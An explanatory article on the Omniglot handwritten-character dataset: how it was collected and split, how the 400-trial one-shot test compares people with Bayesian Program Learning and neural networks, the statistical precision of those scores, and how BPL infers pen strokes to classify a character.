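# One-shot classification on Omniglot: how it is evaluated, and what comparisons with people and Bayesian Program Learning can show

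## What is Omniglot, and how was it made?

Omniglot is a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, real and invented, with 20 drawings of each character. Researchers use it mainly to study one-shot learning, or learning a new concept from a single example. People are good at this. Someone who has seen one Segway, for example, can usually recognize another. Machine-learning systems have tended to need hundreds or thousands of examples, and Omniglot's makers wanted a task on which they could compare people and machines.

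In the best-known version of that task, a participant sees a character from an alphabet they have most likely never learned, above a grid of 20 characters from the same alphabet. The 20 were all drawn by one person, who did not draw the character above them. The participant has to pick which of the 20 is the same character as the one above. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, gave this task to 40 people and several computer models, including their own Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). The people chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, and BPL 3.3%.

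The task on that screen is one-shot classification, which means recognising new examples of a class after seeing a single example of it. Here, each class is a character. Each image in the grid is a support image, the labelled example of its class, and the image at the top is the test image, which many papers call the "query". A test with N candidate classes and K support images for each is an N-way K-shot test, so this one is 20-way one-shot. The error rate is the percentage of test images that a person or model puts in the wrong class, or 100% minus accuracy.

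A score means little without N, the number of candidates, because random guessing gives an error rate of 1 − 1/N, which is 80% with five candidates, 95% with 20 and about 98% with 60. Researchers use tests of all these sizes; *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports experiments from five-way up to 60-way. "One-shot" refers only to the labelled examples of the new character, not to what the person or model learned beforehand. A person has years of reading and writing to draw on, and a model has usually been trained on thousands of images of other characters.

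### From printed alphabets to drawings

The characters come from omniglot.com, an online encyclopedia of writing systems. Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Jason Gross were already collecting the data when Brenden Lake, then a graduate student at MIT, saw it and started working with it, according to Lake's doctoral thesis, *Towards more human-like concept learning in machines* (2014).

The printed characters on the website would have made a poor test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2011) point out in *One shot learning of simple visual concepts*, the first paper on the data, that style and line width differ between alphabets. A model could use these differences without learning anything about the shapes of the letters. A matching task also needs at least two different images of each character, and a printed alphabet supplies only one.

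The researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to copy the alphabets by hand. According to the supplement to the 2015 paper by Lake and colleagues, a web page showed the printed characters of one alphabet in rows, with an empty drawing pad under each. Workers drew by holding down the mouse button and moving the mouse, though some used a trackpad or a tablet. Buttons marked "forward", "back" and "clear" let them redo a stroke. *Concept learning as motor program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2012) gives the instruction as "draw each character as accurately as you can". Every worker had to copy at least one entire alphabet and could go on to others. Twenty different people drew each of the 1,623 characters, producing 32,460 images.

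Each image is black and white and measures 105 by 105 pixels, but many models use smaller versions. *MetaLearnNCA* (2026), for instance, shrinks the drawings to 28 by 28, reducing them from 11,025 pixels to 784. Two of the neural networks in the 2015 comparison used the same size.

The workers were not experts in the scripts, and all 20 people who drew a given character copied the same printed model. Their drawings differ in proportion, steadiness and where the strokes meet. They are much less likely to differ in the character's basic form, as when one literate person writes a Latin "a" with a hook over the top and another writes it as a circle with a stem. The classes in Omniglot are therefore probably less varied than those in ordinary handwriting.

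For each image, the web page also recorded a list of pen positions, each with a horizontal coordinate, a vertical coordinate and a time in milliseconds. The list begins with "START", and "BREAK" marks each point where the drawer lifted the pen. In *Omniglot data set for one-shot learning*, the notes released with the files, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum warn that these recordings are raw. Because the workers used many different browsers and computers, the recorded points are unevenly spaced in both time and distance, and most uses require interpolation first. In January 2019 the three researchers released the recordings again as plain text files with starter code in Python. They hoped more people would train models on the drawing process, since the neural networks of the time were learning only from the finished images.

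Omniglot's recordings show the order and direction of the pen strokes, which a finished character does not. There are usually several ways to draw a character, but the workers agreed surprisingly often, so the pen paths are not mostly noise. For one Cyrillic character, all 20 people used a single stroke and began it at the top right; for one Tagalog character, 19 of the 20 began with the same stroke. In a 2012 study of 20 of the less common alphabets, Lake and colleagues found that 66% of drawings used the most common number of strokes for their character. Some clustering around the most common number is bound to appear in any data, so they compared the result with stroke counts picked at random from one to six, which clustered far less.

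They also wrote a program, called the "simple drawer", that rejoined the points of a real drawing as efficiently as it could with the same number of strokes. For characters of two to five strokes, people's strokes resembled one another much more than they resembled the program's. The gap was smaller for one-stroke characters, because there are fewer ways to draw them. Some of the agreement in order and direction probably comes from people's tendency to start at the top left and draw downwards and to the right whatever they are drawing, which Lake also found in the Omniglot recordings. Even so, people who had never written a script mostly reconstructed similar ways of writing it from one printed example, and the design of BPL grew out of that finding.

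### Many characters, few drawings

Most image datasets of the period had far more examples of each class than Omniglot. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes with thousands of images each. ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind much of the revival of neural networks, has more classes but still has over a thousand pictures of each. In 2011 Lake and colleagues described Omniglot as the "transpose" of MNIST because it has many classes with few examples of each.

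| Dataset | Classes | Examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 digits | about 6,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | about 1,200 |
| Omniglot | 1,623 characters | 20 |

A crude way to classify an image is to find the stored image whose pixels are closest and copy its label. With about 6,000 examples of every digit, methods of this kind reach about 95% accuracy on MNIST. In the 2011 paper, the same approach got 15.7% right with one example of each of 20 characters. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since random guessing would score 10% on MNIST and 5% on the 20-character task, but most of the drop must come from having so few examples. When a model can store thousands of versions of a digit, a new one will nearly always resemble a stored one. With one example, the model needs some prior information about how far two drawings of the same character can differ.

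Omniglot's creators wanted that difficulty because people seem to handle it well. In *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report on work with the dataset, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) argue that collections like ImageNet drove advances in AI but give far more examples of each concept than a person needs. A machine that does well after 1,200 pictures of an object may be learning quite differently from a person who needed one or two, and a test with 1,200 pictures per class would not reveal the difference.

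The large number of classes also helped in studying people. Adults already know the digits and the Latin alphabet, so a study of how they learn needs characters that are new to them. Handwritten characters also fall between the artificial shapes of older psychology experiments, which were so simple that success with them might not carry over to anything else, and photographs of natural scenes, which contain far more structure than any model of the time could capture. People learn and use characters in real life, machine-learning researchers had long worked with them, and Lake and colleagues thought characters allowed a fairly even comparison between people and machines.

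People come to the task with a lifetime of seeing and drawing letters. A machine without that experience would be at a severe disadvantage, so part of Omniglot is set aside for learning as a rough substitute. The 2011 version, which had "over 1600" characters, randomly divided its 50 alphabets into 25 for learning and 25 for testing, and each test mixed 20 characters from different alphabets. By 2015, the candidates in each test came from a single alphabet, and the dataset had the split that is still official.

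### The official split

The released files divide the alphabets into a background set, which a model may learn from, and an evaluation set, reserved for testing. The image counts below come from the listing for the copy of the data in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Each count is the number of characters times 20.

| Set | Alphabets | Characters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 30 | 964 | 19,280 |
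| Evaluation | 20 | 659 | 13,180 |
| Minimal background set 1 | 5 | 136 | 2,720 |
| Minimal background set 2 | 5 | 156 | 3,120 |

To be comparable with the 2015 results, a model should get all its general knowledge about characters from the background set. In their notes, Lake and colleagues count the choice of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, as part of this knowledge. A model may learn from the pen recordings of the background characters as well as their images. The release also includes recordings of the evaluation characters, but in the original test the models received only images of those characters.

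The split keeps each alphabet whole, so a model never trains on some letters of a script and is then tested on the rest. The authors made the split at random, except that they put the six most common alphabets, as judged by the number of Google hits, in the background set. They list these as Latin, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew and Tagalog. Japanese accounts for two of the dataset's 50 alphabets, hiragana and katakana, and both are in the list of background folders that marziosala printed from the released files. The restriction matters for the comparison with people because the participants were in the United States, and anyone who could read Greek would not have been learning Greek letters from one example.

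The remaining 23 background alphabets are varied and include Cyrillic, Bengali, Armenian, Braille, Anglo-Saxon runes and the alien script from the cartoon *Futurama*. The evaluation set includes Ge'ez, Glagolitic, Mongolian and Gurmukhi, which appear in the list of scripts in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) but not among the background folders. An alphabet that is new to a model can still contain familiar shapes, because it may be related to one in the background set. Gurmukhi, for example, belongs to the same Indian family of scripts as Gujarati, which is in the background set.

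The two minimal background sets are subsets of the 30 alphabets, and they exist because 30 is a lot. Hardly anyone can write 30 scripts. The authors offer five as a closer approximation to what an adult has experienced:

- Minimal background set 1 contains Latin, Greek, Korean, Early Aramaic and Balinese.
- Minimal background set 2 contains Latin, Greek, Japanese katakana, Sanskrit and Tagalog.

The evaluation set is the same in both cases. The two minimal sets both include Latin and Greek, so they are not independent samples, and together they cover only eight alphabets. They also match human experience only in the number of scripts. An adult reader has seen the letter "e" a huge number of times, in many people's handwriting and many typefaces, while a model trained on a minimal set gets 20 drawings of it. It is hard to say which is better prepared to classify Balinese characters.

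Many later researchers have not kept to these divisions. Roman and Meyer (2026), in *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised*, regrouped the alphabets to study historical relationships between scripts, with 15 that are fictional or modern, 25 historical ones for training and ten historical ones for evaluation. A result "on Omniglot" may therefore not use the official split, and readers can tell only from the description of the experiment.

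### Differences between alphabets and between drawers

The 15 scripts in Roman and Meyer's fictional or modern group contain 350 characters, a little over a fifth of the total. The group includes any script that appeared after the 18th century, not only those invented for science fiction. This mixture is useful for one-shot classification because few participants will have practised an invented script, but it also makes the dataset an unrepresentative sample of human writing. A script designed for a television series has not had centuries of quick writing by thousands of people to make its shapes easier to write. Braille is even more unusual because its characters are patterns of separate dots, which leave a drawer almost no choice of strokes. Lake and colleagues left out the Braille letters when they estimated how much people's strokes vary from one drawing to the next.

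*Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (Hlynsson, Escalante-B. and Wiskott, 2019) reports that Omniglot's alphabets have from 14 to 55 characters each. The average is about 32. An alphabet with 14 characters has too few for a 20-way test of the original kind. An experimenter using one with 55 must choose which 20 to include, and the choice affects the difficulty. The 2015 test used 20 characters picked to be as diverse as possible, which would tend to make it easier for both people and models by leaving out some of the closest look-alikes.

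Each worker copied at least one alphabet from beginning to end, so all the characters in one person's copy share that person's habits, such as a shaky line, a slant or a preference for small letters. Two drawings of the same character always come from different people, so these shared habits can never lead a model to the right answer. They can mislead it, though, if the same person drew the test image and one of the incorrect candidates. The original test avoids this by taking all 20 candidates from one drawer and the test images from another. It also uses only four people for each alphabet, whom Lake and colleagues describe as "relatively typical drawers". A test that picks its images at random from all 20 drawers can include a test image and an incorrect candidate by the same person, and it will also include some of the clumsier drawings.

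Fifty alphabets with 20 drawers each make 1,000 complete copies. If any workers accepted the offer to draw a second alphabet, fewer than 1,000 people made these copies, and the same person's drawings may appear on both sides of the official split, which separates alphabets but not people. A model could then train on Greek letters by someone whose Mongolian letters are in the test. A "new" character in an Omniglot test therefore comes from a new alphabet, but not necessarily from a new drawer. This overlap is unlikely to help a model much, because a person's style does not identify the character.

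## How were people and machines compared in the original test?

The best-known error rates on Omniglot, 4.5% for people and 3.3% for BPL, come from a fixed set of 400 trials. In the supplement to their 2015 paper, Lake and colleagues describe how they built this set. They took ten of the 20 evaluation alphabets and 20 characters from each, picking the most diverse characters if an alphabet had more than 20. They also chose four typical drawers for each alphabet and split them at random into two pairs.

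Suppose four people, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, each drew the same 20 characters from one alphabet, and Ann is paired with Ben and Cara with Dev. Ann's drawings are the support images, and Ben's are the test images. In each trial, the task is to match one of Ben's drawings to Ann's drawing of the same character. Ben's 20 drawings make a run of 20 trials. Cara and Dev supply a second run, with the same characters in different handwriting. Ten alphabets with two runs each make 20 runs, or 400 trials.

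The test uses only 200 of the evaluation set's 659 characters, each tested twice, and 800 of its 13,180 images. Because the trials are fixed, later researchers can give a new model exactly the same test. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did so with their own neural network in *Local Contrast Learning*. They point out that Munkhdalai and Yu used the official split but created 400 new trials from the evaluation characters, so the resulting score is not strictly comparable with BPL's.

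Within a run, each character is the right answer exactly once. A program could use this to improve its score by ruling out any support image that clearly matches another test image. Neither BPL nor the people had this advantage, because BPL chose the best candidate for each test image separately and no participant saw more than one trial from the same alphabet.

Accounts of the test differ on how the characters were chosen. Kowadlo, Ahmed and Rawlinson (2019), in *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning*, write that the selection was meant to maximise difficulty by including similar characters. The supplement, written by the people who built the test, gives diversity as the aim, which would have had roughly the opposite effect.

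### The human participants

The 40 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States. Before starting, they answered multiple-choice questions about the instructions, and anyone who made a mistake had to return to the instructions until they got every answer right. They then did two practice trials, one with the Latin alphabet and one with the Greek. After each real trial, they saw whether they had picked the right drawing. The test image and the candidates were on the screen together, so participants didn't have to remember any characters.

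Each person did ten trials, one picked at random from each alphabet, because Lake and colleagues wanted nobody to see a character twice. Someone who worked through a whole run would see the same 20 support images 20 times, with feedback, and would soon know them too well for the task to remain one-shot classification.

This precaution left rather little human data. Forty people did ten trials each, giving 400 judgements for the 400 trials, but random selection would not have spread them evenly. If each person's trials were picked independently of everyone else's, only about 255 trials had at least one human answer. BPL answered all 400. The comparison is therefore between a model's score on the whole test and people's score on a random sample of it, with some trials counted more than once. This adds noise but does not favour either side on average.

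In their 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues call 4.5% an upper bound on human error, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. The experiments in the 2015 study typically took 10 to 20 minutes, and the researchers aimed to pay about six dollars an hour, so a participant earned perhaps one or two dollars, with no penalty for wrong answers. People with more time, or with money at stake, would presumably have made fewer mistakes, though Lake and colleagues do not estimate how many fewer.

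The 4.5% figure is an "upper bound" on the error rate people can achieve when they try. The true rate for hurried, unrewarded workers could be higher, and another 40 such workers could easily have scored 5% or 6%.

The human error rate of 4.5% also depends on very few mistakes. It comes from 18 wrong answers in 400, so at least 22 of the 40 people got everything right. Someone who clicked at random would get nine or ten of their ten trials wrong. One such person would account for about half of the errors, and the other 39 would have an error rate of a little over 2%. There is no evidence that this happened. The quiz on the instructions should have kept out people who had not read them, but it would not have caught someone who lost interest halfway through.

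### The models' results

The human error rate predates the 2015 paper. *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*, a 2013 conference paper by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, reports an error rate of 4.5% from an experiment with 40 participants in the United States and 400 trials from ten alphabets. The procedure is the same in both papers, so the 2015 figure almost certainly comes from the same experiment.

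In 2013, BPL was narrowly behind. An earlier version, then called Hierarchical Bayesian Program Learning, had an error rate of 4.8%, or about 19 errors to the people's 18. The other models did much worse:

- Comparing the raw pixels of the two images gave 78.3% errors.
- A simpler model that described characters with rigid stroke-like parts gave 62.5%.
- A Deep Boltzmann Machine, a kind of neural network that learns the statistical structure of images without labels, gave 38%. The hierarchical deep model, which builds on it by grouping similar characters together, gave 34.8%. Without training on the background set, their error rates were 72% and 68.3%.
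- A version of BPL without strokes, in which two drawings of a character could differ only in size, position and blur, gave 18.2% with one way of scoring the match and 31.8% with another.

The 2015 paper by Lake and colleagues has the same figures for people and for the hierarchical deep model, a better result for BPL, and several new competitors. Each percentage corresponds, after rounding, to a whole number of errors in 400 trials, so 3.3% is 13 errors (3.25%). The last column gives a 95% interval for each error rate, calculated from those counts.

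| Classifier | Error rate | Errors in 400 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 95% | 380 (expected) | – |
| Modified Hausdorff distance | 38.8% | 155 | 34.1–43.6% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | 139 | 30.2–39.5% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 54 | 10.5–17.2% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% | 32 | 5.7–11.1% |
| People | 4.5% | 18 | 2.9–7.0% |
| BPL | 3.3% | 13 | 1.9–5.5% |

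The modified Hausdorff distance is an older method of comparing shapes that involves no learning. A program measures the distance from each inked pixel in one drawing to the nearest inked pixel in the other, then averages these distances. It does the same in the opposite direction and keeps the larger average. It then chooses the drawing with the smallest distance from the test image. Lake and colleagues centred the images first so that a character's position on the page would not matter. This method made about half as many errors as the 2013 pixel comparison, probably because it still works when a line is slightly out of place, while a pixel comparison needs the ink to overlap.

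The hierarchical deep model did only slightly better, with 139 errors to 155, even though it had learned from the whole background set and from shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of its images. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The other two networks in the table did far better, so this result didn't show that neural networks in general were poor at the task in 2015.

The convolutional network was of the type that then performed best at recognising objects in photographs. Lake and colleagues adapted a design that had misclassified less than 1% of MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained it to identify which of the 964 background characters an image showed, using 18 drawings of each character for training and two for checking progress. The characters in the one-shot test were not among those 964, so they ignored the network's final output and used the activity of its last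 hidden layer, a list of 3,000 numbers, as a description of each image. The support image whose description was most similar to the test image's counted as the network's answer.

The Siamese network, which came from separate work by Gregory Koch, Richard Zemel and Salakhutdinov, made 32 errors. Its training was closer to the test because it learned to judge whether two drawings showed the same character. It also trained on distorted copies of the drawings.

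Unlike all of these, BPL looks for a sequence of pen strokes that could have produced both drawings. It made fewer errors than any other model in the table, and fewer than the people.

### How precise are these figures?

In a test of 400 trials, each trial counts for a quarter of a percentage point, so the gap between people and BPL amounts to five trials.

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's method, a standard way of estimating the range of true error rates that fit an observed count. It works better than the simplest formula when errors are rare. If p is the observed error rate and n the number of trials, the ends of the interval are

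(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the people, p is 0.045 and n is 400, which gives 2.9% to 7.0%. For BPL, p is 0.0325, which gives 1.9% to 5.5%. The two intervals overlap for most of their length.

A difference can be statistically significant even when the two intervals overlap, so it is better to look at the difference directly. The observed gap is 1.25 percentage points in BPL's favour, and its 95% interval runs from 3.9 points in BPL's favour to 1.4 points in people's. If people and BPL had the same error rate, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 36% of tests of this size. Researchers would need about 3,700 trials each for people and BPL to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 1.25 points.

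These calculations treat the trials as 400 independent events, like tosses of a coin, and they are not. There are several reasons why errors are likely to come in clusters:

- The trials in a run share their support images. If Ann drew one character badly, it could attract wrong answers for several of Ben's drawings.
- The two runs from an alphabet use the same characters. If two of them look nearly alike, they will cause trouble in both runs.
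- Each person gave ten of the human answers, and someone careless or in a hurry could get several wrong.

A common way to allow for clustering is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in a cluster and r measures how strongly results within a cluster are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With runs of 20 trials, even a weak correlation of 0.05, chosen for illustration, would make the 400 trials equivalent to about 205 independent ones. BPL's interval would then widen from 1.9–5.5% to about 1.6–6.7%.

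The number of alphabets matters more than the number of trials for estimating how people and BPL would do on other alphabets, and the test used only ten. An unusually easy or confusing alphabet could change either score by more than the five trials that separate them.

The data therefore support what Lake and colleagues wrote in 2015, that BPL's error rate was "similar" to people's. Both probably make mistakes on a few percent of trials, and both are clearly better than the convolutional network, which made 54 errors. The data do not show that BPL is better than people. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) states that the system's performance "matched or exceeded" that of the people tested. This is a fair description of the scores, since BPL made 13 errors and people made 18, but readers could easily take it as a claim about people in general. The participants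 also had no incentive, and more motivated people might have made as few errors as BPL, or fewer.

The comparison between people and the Siamese network is also less certain than it looks. Lake and colleagues describe the network's 8.0% error rate as "about twice as high" as the rates for people and BPL. But a gap of 14 errors between the network and people would arise by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold, even before allowing for clusters. The network's gap from BPL is 19 errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

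Later papers sometimes give margins of error that look far smaller. Xu and colleagues, for example, report an accuracy of 98.92% ± 0.04 on the 400 trials. They ran their network on the same trials 100 times, so the margin shows how much its score varied between runs, but not how much it would vary with a different set of 400 trials. Their score amounts to about four errors, for which Wilson's method gives an error rate of 0.4% to 2.5%.

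### Was the comparison fair?

Lake and colleagues tried seven versions of the convolutional network, with different depths and layer sizes, and reported the one that did best on the one-shot task itself. Researchers normally choose between versions on separate data and use the test only once, at the end, because the best score on the test may be partly due to luck. If the seven networks had been equally good and had made their errors independently, the best would have beaten the average by about 2.3 points through luck alone. The real effect was probably smaller, since all seven were tested on the same trials and would have misclassified many of the same drawings.

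Choosing the network by its test results helped the network, so it cannot explain BPL's lead. Without that advantage, the network's error rate might be 14% or 15%, which would make the lead larger. The choice matters more when 13.5% is used as a baseline for a new neural network, because that figure is slightly harder to beat with a model chosen without looking at the test.

BPL also had more than one attempt. Its developers knew in 2013 that it had made about 19 errors, and the revised version made about 13, apparently on the same trials. They report setting many of its parameters by cross-validation, testing each setting on background characters held back from training, and there is no sign that they fitted BPL to the test. Still, when researchers revise a model after seeing its score, they are more likely to keep changes that happen to suit that test. The improvement is also small enough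 to be partly luck.

A larger difference is that BPL learned from the pen recordings of the background characters as well as the finished images, while the networks had only the images. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), which presents another neural network for the task, notes this difference next to its own results. In the test itself, every model received only images. The recordings gave BPL an unfair advantage if the purpose of the comparison is to find which method learns most from the same data. But people also know how letters are drawn, having drawn thousands of them, so the recordings arguably brought BPL closer to the human participants.

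The models also used images of different resolutions. The convolutional network and the hierarchical deep model used images of 28 by 28 pixels, while the Siamese network and BPL used the full 105 by 105. Shrinking a drawing can close a small gap between two strokes, and in some scripts that gap may be the only difference between two characters. Lake and colleagues do not report how the first two models would have performed at full resolution, so it is unclear how much of their error comes from the smaller images.

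Unlike the models, people had practice trials and feedback, but these probably made little difference. Each alphabet came up only once, so the feedback could not teach anyone the characters. It may have shown people how much two drawings of the same character can differ, but BPL had learned about that kind of variation from the background set.

### Misquoted figures

Papers report these results as either error rates or accuracies. People's 4.5% error rate is the same as 95.5% accuracy, and BPL's 3.3% error rate is the same as 96.7% accuracy. Researchers, including the dataset's creators, have made mistakes when reporting these figures.

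The 2019 progress report gives BPL's error rate as 3.3% in its results table and in the section on one-shot classification. In the closing discussion, however, Lake and colleagues write that BPL "achieves a one-shot classification error rate of 4.5% on the original task". That is the human error rate, probably given by mistake. The same figure appears in both the preprint and the published article. Anyone who relied on the discussion would think that people and BPL had tied. They might also conclude that a new model with a 4% error rate had beaten BPL, when it had made three more errors.

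Xu and colleagues report the correct accuracy for BPL, 96.7%, but cite the 2013 paper for it in their table. The version of BPL in that paper had an error rate of 4.8%, or 95.2% accuracy, which is slightly below the human score rather than above it. Kowadlo and colleagues correctly give 95.5% for people and 96.7% for BPL, taking their figures from the 2019 report.

*Attentive Recurrent Comparators* reports 97.75% accuracy for one of its own networks on characters from a single alphabet, which is an error rate of 2.25%, or nine errors in 400. This figure is also easy to confuse with BPL's 96.7%, which appears in the same table.

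## How does Bayesian Program Learning recognise a new character?

BPL represents a character as a procedure for drawing it. From a single image, it works out several ways a pen could have made the marks. It then checks whether the same movements, with small changes, could have made a second image. If they could, the two images probably show the same character.

A capital T is a convenient example, although the Latin alphabet is not in the test. Two people's Ts may have few black pixels in common, but both people probably drew a bar from left to right, lifted the pen, and drew a stem down from about the middle of the bar. Their Ts differ in the length and slant of the lines and in where exactly the stem begins. Lake and colleagues call this kind of drawing procedure a probabilistic program because it leaves such details to chance and produces a slightly different T each time it runs.

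### How the model draws a character

The model has three levels. A character type, written ψ, is the general plan for a T. A token, θ, is the set of pen movements that one person makes when drawing one T. The image, I, is the resulting grid of black and white pixels. BPL gives the three a joint probability:

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

- P(ψ) is the probability that a character would have this plan at all, judging by the characters in the background set.
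- P(θ | ψ) is the probability of these particular movements, given the plan. It is low if the stem starts far from where the plan puts it.
- P(I | θ) is the probability of the image, given the movements. It is low if there is ink where the pen never went, or no ink where it did.

For several drawings of one character, the model includes the last two factors once per drawing but P(ψ) only once, because the drawings share a plan.

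The plan consists of strokes. A stroke is everything the pen does between touching the paper and leaving it, and it may contain several sub-strokes, which are simpler movements separated by brief pauses. An L drawn without lifting the pen is one stroke with two sub-strokes. If κ is the number of strokes, Sᵢ the i-th stroke and Rᵢ its relation to the strokes before it, then

P(ψ) = P(κ) × ∏ᵢ P(Sᵢ) × P(Rᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

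To generate a character, BPL picks the number of strokes, then the number of sub-strokes in each. It builds every sub-stroke from a library of 1,250 basic movements, called primitives. The choice of each primitive depends on the one before it, because some sequences, such as right angles and repeated movements, are more common than others.

Each primitive describes a smooth curve whose shape is determined by five control points, and these points can vary around the primitive's average. Any arrangement of the points has some probability, so BPL can also represent a shape that is not in its library.

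The relations determine where each stroke begins, and there are four kinds:

- **Independent:** the stroke begins at a position that does not depend on earlier strokes.
- **Start:** it begins where an earlier stroke began.
- **End:** it begins where an earlier stroke ended.
- **Along:** it begins somewhere along an earlier stroke, as the stem of a T does.

Lake and colleagues estimated the proportions of the four relations between strokes at 34%, 5%, 11% and 50%. None of these relations specifies where a stroke finishes. In a capital A, the plan can place the start of the crossbar on the left leg, but it cannot require the crossbar to reach the right leg. Lake and colleagues list such connections among the features that people see in characters but BPL does not represent, along with parallel lines, symmetry and optional parts such as the bar through a 7.

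To produce a token, the model randomly varies the control points, the size of each sub-stroke and the places where strokes meet, then rescales and shifts the whole drawing. The kind of relation between strokes stays the same, so the stem of a T always begins along the bar, though not always at the same point.

An ink model then turns the pen's path into an image. It lays ink along the path, widens it to the thickness of a pen line, and gives each of the 11,025 pixels a probability of being black. It also adds an adjustable amount of blur and random pixel errors, which help with recognition. Without them, a path that narrowly missed the real line would score almost as badly as one in the wrong place, and the program would have little to guide it towards a better fit.

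### What did the designers build in, and what does BPL learn?

Lake and colleagues supplied the general form of the model, and BPL learns the quantities within it from the 30 background alphabets.

| Part of the model | Built in | Learned | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes | Strokes consist of sub-strokes, which are smooth curves | The primitives, their sizes and usual order; how many strokes characters have | Pen recordings |
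| Starting positions | Positions can differ between first, second and later strokes | Where strokes usually begin | Pen recordings |
| Relations | The four kinds | How common each kind is | Programs fitted to images |
| Variation between drawings | Which features can vary | How much the strokes vary | Programs fitted to images |
| Ink | The drawing procedure | Two settings for the ink | Images paired with recordings |

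Lake and colleagues derived the primitives from the pen recordings. They converted each recording to one position every 50 milliseconds and marked a pause wherever the pen had moved less than a pixel. They then cut the strokes at these pauses and discarded very short pieces, which left about 55,000 sub-strokes. A clustering program grouped similar sub-strokes into the 1,250 primitives, or 350 when only five background alphabets were used. In the recordings, people also tended to start at the top left, most strongly on the first stroke.

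The researchers had to estimate how strokes relate to one another and how much a stroke should vary between drawings of the same character, because the recordings do not show either directly. They ran BPL on 800 background images, using provisional settings from an earlier model, and counted the relations in about 1,600 of the resulting programs. They then refitted those programs to other drawings of the same characters and measured how far the control points, sizes and joins had moved.

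Unlike BPL, most of the neural networks that researchers have compared with it were trained without the pen recordings. Lake and colleagues noted this difference in 2013. The test supplies only images, so BPL has to infer the strokes.

### Finding the strokes in an image

Even a T can be drawn in many ways. Someone could draw the stem first, draw either line backwards, or draw the left half of the bar and the stem in one movement and then add the right half. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of line segments, so BPL cannot try them all. According to the supplement to the 2015 paper, it searches in four stages.

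BPL first thins every line in the image to a width of one pixel and marks the points where lines end or fork. A T becomes three end points and one fork, joined by three segments. Thinning often creates false forks, so BPL draws the largest circle that fits inside the original ink around each fork and merges forks whose circles touch.

**2. Propose ways to draw it.** An imaginary pen takes a random walk over this skeleton until it has covered every segment. Each complete walk is a "parse", a possible division of the character into strokes. At a fork, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(−λa), where a is the angle the pen would have to turn and λ sets how strongly the walk favours going straight. Lifting the pen counts as a 45-degree turn, and retracing a line counts as a 90-degree turn.

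In an example from the supplement, the pen reaches a fork where it can continue at 0, 28 or 47 degrees. If λ were 0.05 per degree, a value chosen here for illustration, the pen would go straight on about 69% of the time, take the 28-degree branch 17% of the time and lift off 7% of the time. BPL changes λ from walk to walk, so some walks are nearly predictable and others are more random. It stops after 150 parses, or sooner if it has found 100 different strokes.

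**3. Keep the best five.** BPL smooths each stroke and looks for good places to divide it into sub-strokes. It then scores each parse by how probable its strokes and relations are, given what it learned from the background set, and keeps the five best. For the T, a bar followed by a stem should score higher than a parse in which one stroke runs halfway along the bar and turns down the stem, because that parse needs a separate stroke for the rest of the bar.

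**4. Fit the parses to the image.** The program adjusts the curves of the five surviving parses to match the original pixels as closely as possible. It also reconsiders the order and direction of the strokes, trying every combination if there are five or fewer, and checks whether splitting or merging strokes would improve the parse.

The result is five complete drawing programs for the support image, each with a weight that reflects how well it explains that image.

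### Scoring a match

To compare a support image with a test image, BPL refits each of the five programs to the test image. It may bend, stretch and move the strokes, but it keeps their number, order and relations. If I_S is the support image and I_T the test image, the score is approximately

log P(I_T | I_S) ≈ log Σᵢ wᵢ × max_θ [P(I_T | θ) × P(θ | ψᵢ)]

Here wᵢ is the weight of program i, and the weights add up to 1. The expression in square brackets involves a trade-off between P(I_T | θ) and P(θ | ψᵢ). Large changes to the strokes may raise the first by matching the test image's pixels better, but they lower the second, because people rarely vary a character that much. BPL searches for the movements that give the highest product. It also averages P(θ | ψᵢ) over ten slightly different versions of each program, because one drawing isn't enough to determine the character's typical proportions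 exactly.

Suppose the support image is a T. If the test image is another T with a crooked stem, small changes to the first T's strokes are enough to reproduce it, and the score is high. If it is the Greek letter Γ, the stem has to slide to the far left of the bar, which is possible but improbable. If it is a plus sign, the T's program has no stroke that puts ink above the bar, so it has to treat those pixels as errors. The Γ and the plus sign should both score much lower than the second T.

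Lake and colleagues show the scores for a real character in their 2015 paper. The five programs for that character had log scores of −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723. The gap of 88 between the first two means that the first program is about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second. They refitted the five programs to three test images and got scores of −646, −1,276 and −1,794. Only the image that scored −646 showed the same character. This example compares three test images with one support image, whereas a trial in the original test compares one test image with 20 support images.

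Even with gaps that large, the other four programs can matter, because the best program for one drawing is not always the best for another. In a similar example from the 2013 paper, the second program's weight put it 60 points behind the first. On one test image, however, the second program's fit was about −1,980, while the first's was about −2,120. Even after the 60-point deduction, the second program scored higher and accounted for nearly all of the final score of −2,041.

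BPL also makes the comparison in reverse, by finding five programs for the test image and refitting them to the support image. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of

log [P(I_T | I_S) × P(I_S | I_T) / P(I_S)]

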